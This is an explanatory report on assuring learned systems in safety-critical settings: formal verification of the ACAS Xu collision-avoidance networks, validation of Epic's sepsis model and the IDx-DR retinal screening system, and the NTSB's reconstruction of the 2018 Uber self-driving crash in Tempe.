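Once the solver has fixed the case for every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, can solve these quickly. But the number of combinations of cases doubles with each added unit. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in every case.

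The Reluplex solver avoids most of the combinations in practice. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, and repairs these inconsistencies one by one. It splits a unit into its two cases, on and off, only after repairing it five times. It also keeps calculating tighter limits on each value, which often show that a unit must be on or off. In the ACAS Xu networks, once Reluplex had split about 10 per cent of the units, the limits often determined the cases of all the others.

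### A small example

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units a and b, and one output y:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Katz and colleagues ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and proceeds as follows:

1. The output y is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals a + b, so the solver raises a to 0.5.
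3. The first unit has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible for a ReLU. The solver raises the unit's input to 0.5.
4. That input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The input of the second unit must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output b can stay at 0.

All the equations now hold, and x = 0.5 is a solution. The solver did not have to split either unit.

A proof rules out solutions. Suppose engineers want to show that y never reaches 1.5 when x lies between 0 and 1. The first unit's input lies between 0 and 1, so that unit is always on. The second unit's input lies between −1 and 0, so that unit is always off. The output therefore equals x and cannot exceed 1.

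If x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, these limits are no longer enough to prove the property. Each hidden unit could output up to 1, so the limits only guarantee that y is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the first unit into two cases. If it is on, x is at least 0, the second unit is off, and y = x ≤ 1. If it is off, x is at most 0 and y = −x ≤ 1. Neither case allows 1.5, so the property holds. The solver needed two cases instead of four because fixing the state of one unit also fixed the other.

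### Which properties held

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions. None of the five answered more than three within four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. They then tested ten properties that matter for collision avoidance:

| Situation | Required output | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
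| Distant and much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than own aircraft | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Near intruder approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
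| Intruder far away (two versions) | "Clear of conflict" | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated |
| Nearby intruder after a weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |

The proofs for the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing.

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of the second property acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That judgement may be reasonable, but it means that engineers relaxed a requirement after the networks had failed it. A solver cannot determine whether the network or the requirement was wrong. The other violation was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown. Katz and colleagues planned to correct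 it by retraining the network, after which engineers would have to repeat every proof about it.

Short descriptions of the properties can make the proofs sound broader than they are. In one version of the property about a distant intruder, the distance ranges from 12,000 to 62,000 feet, but the relative heading may vary by only 0.005 radians, less than a thousandth of a full circle. The proof covers one of the 45 networks. Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and kept it small, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

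### Adding the aircraft's motion

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output at one moment. In flight, the aircraft turns, and a second later a network computes a new advisory from the new positions. A correct turn may come too late to prevent a collision, and the next advisory may correct a wrong turn before it does any harm. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the controller together with the motion it causes.

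Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the prototype networks. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. They define an unsafe state as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation, and divide all such states into 1,267,200 groups.
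2. For each group, they compute where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. If the networks would have output a different advisory, the aircraft could not have reached the collision by that path.
4. They repeat this until no path is left or until a path reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active.

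A path that reaches this distance is an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision. The search usually found one in less than a minute. To check that the collisions were not caused by rounding, Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and exact numbers, and the aircraft still collided.

In one of these encounters, the system's own aircraft was slow and the intruder fast. The networks output a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might solve this. In a second, more troubling encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where the value of its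 bearing jumps from −π to π although its position hardly changes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

They also proved safety in two restricted cases. In one, the system's own aircraft flew at a fixed 200 feet per second and the intruder at a fixed 185. In the other, both speeds could vary, but the system's own aircraft had to fly at between 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h) and 1,200, far faster than most drones fly. Both proofs cover only a system that rounds its inputs to the grid. Engineers could build that rounding into the aircraft, which would give the network a finite number of answers, like the table it replaced.

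Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same assumptions. In batches of 1.5 million encounters, they found an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when the vertical separation was changing. In 150 million encounters of the second type, no colliding aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964. Simulation estimates how often collisions happen but can easily miss rare combinations of conditions, which the backward search finds without showing how often they would occur. Bak and Tran ran the networks but not the table, so their results don't show whether the compression caused these collisions or the table would have led to them too.

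### Falling back on the table

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes a hybrid that uses the networks only where engineers can show that the networks agree with the table. Before the system enters service, engineers divide the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are points of the table. For each box, they compute every advisory that the network could output inside it. The box passes if the table allows all of these advisories there. If it fails, the engineers store the table's entries for that box on the aircraft as a safety net. In flight, a check module determines which box the current state is in, then uses the network if that box passed and the stored entries if it failed. Pagetti (2023) describes the same arrangement as a backup for places where the networks replicate the table poorly.

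The engineers tested this for aircraft at equal altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate tool cleared most of them in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar solver then took two to three days to check the rest. For the networks from the Reluplex study, the failed boxes took up 974 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,000 boxes, or 13 per cent. Newly trained networks had about 170 failed boxes.

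The engineers both trained and tested the new networks on the whole table. The table contains everything the networks should reproduce, so the aim is for them to memorise it, whereas testing a pedestrian detector on its training data would be a serious mistake.

The fixed speeds are a weakness. The engineers argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, but most of the collisions Bak and Tran found in simulations involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many. Even if the networks fully agreed with the table, they would be only as safe as the table.

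The check module is a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks a system while it operates and intervenes when a safety limit is at risk. John Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* explains how a monitor can make up for an unreliable main system. Suppose the main system fails in one situation out of 10,000, and reviewers put the chance that the monitor contains any fault at one in 1,000. The chance that both fail in a given situation is then at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

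Multiplying these two probabilities is safer than multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written versions of a program, because those versions may fail on the same difficult cases. The second factor here is the probability that the monitor has any fault, so the calculation already allows for a faulty monitor that misses every failure. But reviewers can justify such a low figure only if the monitor is simple and has explicit requirements. The ACAS Xu check module is simple, since it compares a few numbers with a list of boxes. Rushby also proposes monitors for cars that would check that the road ahead is free of obstacles, but these would still have to detect the obstacles.

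### Why the method does not carry over to cameras

An ACAS Xu network has five numerical inputs, while a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million. Networks large enough to process such pictures are hard for solvers to verify, but the main obstacle is specifying the property to be verified. Engineers can describe an intruder straight ahead by setting bounds on distance, bearing, heading and speed, but no one can write bounds on pixel values that include every picture of a pedestrian and exclude all others. Such a specification would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary. The National Academies make the same point about specifying that a picture contains a car.

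A solver can check local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when each number in a chosen input changes by at most a small amount δ. Katz and colleagues used the solver Reluplex to check this for five inputs to an ACAS Xu network. For one of them, Reluplex found that the advisory could change within δ = 0.05 and proved that it could not change within δ = 0.025.

For a camera, such a proof covers only pictures that closely resemble the chosen one. A pedestrian who takes a single step changes many pixels by more than δ. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is right. A robust network that misses the pedestrian in the original picture also misses her in all the similar ones. According to the National Academies, these methods cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks,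 a type common in image recognition. Better solvers will help with scale, but engineers still have to specify the property to be proved.

The hybrid ACAS Xu can also fall back on a trusted table, but no table of correct answers exists for street scenes. A monitor could instead flag pictures that differ from the training data (out-of-distribution detection), though the National Academies warn that such detection will never be perfect.

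Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, distinguish between safety problems caused by the difficulty of the task and those caused by the machine learning technique. ACAS Xu has mainly the second kind. In slides for a certification working group, Pagetti (2022) calls it the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)", where the surrogate is the network and the truth is the table. This simplicity depends on sensors and tracking software, which reduce the surrounding air traffic to a few numbers that the networks take as input. If the sensors miss a glider, the proofs about the networks still hold, but they don't show that the aircraft will avoid it. In a car with cameras, the learned component itself has to identify objects and estimate their distances.

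### Aviation rules for learned components

Network weights cannot provide the traceability that DO-178C requires, so regulators and industry are writing new rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal, which the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates to 10 November 2025, sets out a general framework. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for particular fields of aviation.

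Since 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have run a joint committee on machine learning. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), sets out what a new standard would need. The standard is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, the committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still lists ED-324 as under development.

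The draft is a process standard, like DO-178C, so compliance with it would again be indirect evidence of safety. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* already uses the committee's work to structure an assurance argument for ACAS Xu. The argument for the hybrid design alone has about 120 elements.

The US FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It favours introducing AI gradually and distinguishes learned systems, whose behaviour engineers freeze before use, from learning systems, which continue to change in service. The roadmap sets out principles and plans but does not itself give manufacturers a way to get a network approved. The ACAS Xu networks are learned systems that engineers trained on known answers. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis, targeted for June 2027, of the gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns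 by trial and error.

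## Sepsis alerts and retinal screening: learned systems in medicine

Medical systems usually learn from patient records or doctors' judgements, which contain mistakes, whereas the ACAS Xu networks were trained to reproduce a table of correct answers. Medical systems are also usually used in hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Two American systems deal with these problems differently. Epic's sepsis model calculates a risk score for almost every adult in a hospital, for a condition that doctors find hard to define. IDx-DR looks for one eye disease in photographs from one type of camera.

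### The sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records in many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the sum into a risk. Anyone with access to such a model can read every weight, so the opacity associated with neural networks does not explain its failures.

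External validation means testing a model on data from a place that did not supply its training data. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did this for Epic's model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They took the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. Their figures, with the gaps filled in by subtraction, give this table:

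| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model caught, was 33 per cent (843 of 2,552). Specificity, the share of stays without sepsis that triggered no alert, was 83 per cent. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, was 12 per cent, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had recognised many of the cases the model caught themselves. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

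All these figures depend on where the hospital sets the alert threshold. Discrimination, the ability to rank patients with the condition above patients without it, does not depend on the threshold. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 7, 3 and 2. The patient who scored 8 ranks above all three patients without sepsis, and the one who scored 4 ranks above two of them. That is five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. But at a threshold of 6, the model catches only one of the two sepsis cases.

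Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They tested the first version. Epic released a second version in 2022, and it performs better.

### Two definitions of the same illness

Differences between patients explain only part of the lower figure. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal ones and discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

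Under Epic's definition, a model can do well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, so its alerts can be accurate but too late to help. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. Jenna Wiens, who worked on a later evaluation, suspects that some of the model's data encode doctors' suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors*, 2024).

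Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, because the two sides had defined the start of sepsis differently. Their disagreement is an example of the semantic gap, since "detect sepsis early" is incomplete as a requirement without a definition of who has sepsis and when it began.

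A study of the second version shows how much the definition of sepsis can affect the model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, with the same model scores. They counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis, and the model's AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively.

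### A trial of retinal screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to detect the disease without a clinician reading the retinal image. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

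*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports on the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and depth scans of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded the pictures without knowing the software's result. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

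The researchers could compare the experts' and the software's results for 819 participants. The experts found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software detected 173 of these, a sensitivity of 87 per cent. It correctly classified 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 90 per cent. It missed one of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight.

Both results exceeded the targets the company had agreed, which were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. Sensitivity exceeded its target only narrowly. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 82 to 91 per cent, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent. If the software had been wrong about all 40 participants who had no complete expert grading, its sensitivity would have been 81 per cent.

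Of the software's 238 positive results, 73 per cent were right, compared with 12 per cent of the sepsis alerts. Some of this difference comes from how common each condition was. About 24 per cent of the trial's participants had the disease, partly because the researchers sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes, whereas sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the Michigan stays. If only 7 per cent of the trial's participants had had the disease, about 39 per cent of the software's positive results would have been right, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

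### Narrowing the context

The trial's results apply to a small range of uses, and the authorisation keeps the software close to that range. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* and the fuller copy in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* contain these restrictions:

- **Patients:** adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.
- **Camera:** the Topcon NW400 and no other.
- **Image quality:** the software checks the photographs and gives no diagnosis if they are too poor.
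- **Purpose:** diabetic retinopathy only, with a warning not to rely on the software for any other disease.
- **Changes:** a protocol defines how large a change to the algorithm requires a new submission to the FDA.

These limits resemble the operational design domain of an automated vehicle, but they are easier to enforce because a clinic can check the patient's history and the camera before it takes a picture, whereas rain can start in the middle of a drive. The clinic also has time to respond when the software gives no answer, and the instructions then call for an immediate retest or a referral to an eye specialist. This follow-up matters because ten of the 33 trial participants whose photographs were too poor for the software to assess had the disease.

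The restrictions leave some patients without the system's benefits and some diseases undetected. In the trial, eleven people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result. Those results were correct for retinopathy, but a patient could easily take one to mean that her eyes were healthy.

Using the software in a wider context requires new evidence. A later version works with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast picture per eye and shows less of the retina. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the developers tested this version in another prospective study at eight primary care sites in 2023. Manufacturers can plan for this expense because they decide when to change the camera.

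Narrow limits explain only part of the difference between the two systems. Retinopathy leaves visible marks in a photograph, and specialists have long had a scale for grading them. The sepsis model has to predict an illness that is still developing, from records that busy staff keep for other purposes. A hospital could restrict the model to one ward and still have no agreed start date for each patient's sepsis.

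### How distribution shift arises

Distribution shift, in which new data no longer resemble the training data, can arise in two ways. Let x be a patient's record and y the answer to whether the patient has sepsis. The probability of meeting a particular combination of the two is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

The first factor describes how often each record occurs. The second describes how likely a patient with a given record is to have sepsis. Either can change while the model stays the same.

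The first factor changes when a model moves to a hospital with different patients. The National Academies give the example of an imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at one that treats veterans or rural patients. A model can have a low average error but do badly on rare cases, and its error rate then rises wherever those cases are common. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes such a pattern in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The first version of the sepsis model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

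The retinal software also did worse outside the laboratory. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to poorer photographs by newly trained staff and to a less selective group of patients. They also attribute it to a difference unrelated to distribution shift: the experts in the trial saw wider, stereoscopic images and could find disease that did not show in the software's images.

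The mix of patients can also change within a single hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Over about six weeks, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients by then, because they had cancelled planned operations, but the number of alerts still rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

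The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. More alerts may have been appropriate, since the remaining patients were sicker. The link between symptoms and sepsis may also have changed, since a fever and rapid breathing could now point to a new virus. The researchers did not measure how many of the alerts were right.

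A model's alerts can also change the data it is later trained on. Under one common definition, a patient counts as a sepsis case if they have failing organs and a doctor has ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the patient counts as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. If early treatment prevents the organ damage, a correct alert can look false. A hospital that retrains the model on such records is training it partly on the effects of its earlier alerts.

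### Local validation and what it costs

Supporters of learned systems can reply that hospitals can train a model on their own patients, test it before use and monitor it afterwards. Epic designed the second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees, so that each health system can fit it to its own records.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the model's first and second versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 7 to 14 per cent of the first version's alerts were correct, compared with 13 to 26 per cent of the second's.

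This is good evidence that the second version is better, but it does not show how much local training contributed. The two versions use different algorithms, and none of the four systems tested the new algorithm without local training. The second version was also trained on the same general definition of sepsis that the researchers used to test it.

A model still needs local testing after local training. One health system needed an alert threshold of 14, on a scale from 0 to 100, to catch 60 per cent of cases, while another needed 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss far more cases than it expected. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, the researchers left out 30 per cent of sepsis cases for this reason. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42 per cent of all cases there rather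 than 60.

The clearest drawback is the time staff spend on alerts. At the same threshold, they would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within 12 hours. If each alert took five minutes (an invented figure), finding one case would take between 1¾ and 3 hours. Hospitals can suppress repeated alerts for the same patient, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

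Validation also needs data. Mass General Brigham, the health system in the Massachusetts study, trained the model on about 250,000 encounters. It then let the model run for five and a half months without showing the scores to clinicians. Large health systems can do this, but small hospitals see few cases. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60 per cent to within five percentage points either way, with 95 per cent confidence, a hospital needs roughly

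1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370 cases of sepsis.

Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals together had that many cases in under two weeks. Its two smallest had 102 between them in the five and a half months, so they would need about 20 months to reach the same number, and their patients or treatments may have changed by then.

Monitoring has a similar limit. A hospital can detect unusual records as soon as they arrive, but it can't tell whether the scores still predict sepsis until it has waited for the outcomes and decided which patients had it. Dutta and colleagues checked the model weekly and found no decline, though only over those five and a half months. Clean comparisons become difficult once a hospital relies on a model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. They add that health systems commonly adopt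 such tools without any internal validation. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

Even thorough validation of this kind measures predictions, not patients' health. The 2026 study at four health systems was not designed to determine whether the alerts saved lives.

### Approving changes in advance

Retraining can correct for distribution shift, but it produces a model that nobody has approved. IDx-DR's authorisation dealt with this by defining which changes were large enough to need a new submission. A predetermined change control plan goes further, because the FDA approves certain future changes along with the device.

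According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), such a plan should have three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The methods for developing, testing and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application. The FDA first finalized the guidance in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024), and the current version dates from August 2025.

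The plans are now also part of the definition of a type of device. In June, the FDA (2026) published an order covering machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images and comes with such a plan. The order places this software in class II, the middle of the agency's three risk classes. The classification has applied since February 2023.

If the maker of a retinal test plans to retrain it every year, its plan might require each new version to reach a sensitivity of 85 per cent on 200 patients with the disease whose images were not used in training. The FDA could then examine this rule in advance, much as an assessor examines a test procedure for ordinary software. But with 200 patients, chance alone typically shifts the measured sensitivity by about 2.5 percentage points. If the maker trains ten versions and releases the one with the highest score, that version will probably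 look better than it is. The 200 patients must also resemble the people who will be tested next year, or the result may not apply to them.

Software under such a plan can still be a learned system in the FAA's sense, since engineers can freeze each version before use. The plan lets them replace one frozen version with the next. Such replacements raise a question that also arises when companies update vehicles in service. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes to the device. In the spring of 2020 the patients changed although the sepsis model had not, and the University of Michigan depended on its nurses to notice the change.

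## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in detail.

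Conditions that night were well within the system's operational design domain. Uber allowed testing by day or night at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), except in heavy rain or snow. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was on a route that Uber had mapped and its test cars had driven about 50,000 times.

### How the software predicted movement

The car had cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. From their data, the software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path in three steps:

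1. It assigned the object a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, usually got the goal of continuing along that lane.
2. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to generate possible paths.
3. If one of these paths crossed the car's own, it changed the car's speed or direction.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history. A single position doesn't show where an object is heading, so until the software had collected new positions, it could use at most the object's goal to predict its path. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and assumed that they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from their observed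 speed and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

### The last six seconds

The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. She was walking from left to right towards the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
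| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

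Each time the software reclassified her, except the last, it predicted that she would stand still. When it kept a classification long enough to use her past positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car. After the last reclassification, 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that her path would be in the car's own lane. It never predicted that she would walk across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. The car slowed slightly for a planned right turn, not in response to her.

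The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. The system then held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and the delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the system didn't alert her when the delay began.

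After that second, the system was designed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the two limits. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

These rules meant that the car would hardly ever brake hard for someone who stayed in its path. The system defined an emergency as a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and a second later the car would be even closer to the person. The car would brake hard only if the situation had eased during that second, for example because the person had moved.

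Earlier braking would have reduced the force of the impact by an amount that depends on the braking limits. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. If it had started to brake immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have reached her at 30 to 35 mph, because at a jerk of 5 m/s³ the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have reached her at a little over 20 mph.

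### What a perfect classifier would have changed

The NTSB notes that automated driving relies on machine learning, though its report does not describe how Uber trained its classifier. The unstable classification is the cause most closely tied to learned perception. A perfect classifier would have removed it, but would also have hidden the fault in the tracking design, because the software lost an object's history only when the object's class changed. Uber was able to correct that design without a perfect classifier, by changing the software after the crash to keep an object's earlier positions even when its class changes.

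What counts as perfect classification also depends on how the classes are defined. A person pushing a bicycle could reasonably count as a pedestrian or as a bicyclist. If Uber had chosen "bicyclist" and the classifier had applied that definition without error, the software would probably have predicted that Herzberg would continue along the left lane. This is the semantic gap again, because a classifier can match its specification exactly and still lead to a fatal prediction.

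The missing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk was a gap in the specification that a perfect classifier would not have fixed. Such a classifier might still have saved Herzberg, because the software could then have predicted her path from her steady walking speed. It could not have done this for someone who stood at the kerb and suddenly stepped out. The specification gap and the classification failure are also hard to separate completely. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk, and in another it calls object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system.

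Better classification would not have changed the braking rules either. Even a system that recognises every pedestrian instantly will sometimes have little time to react, for instance when a child runs out from behind a parked van. McDermid and colleagues propose a separate analysis of decisions that would be undesirable even if the system had a perfect model of its surroundings. Uber's decision not to brake hard when braking could only soften an impact is a clear example.

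Uber had a reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking contributed to any of these. Uber later removed action suppression and still reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency brake would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact, slightly before Uber's system recognised an emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the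 other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so these results may be optimistic. Tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, provide some independent support. Thatcham drove the same model towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber later solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking systems.

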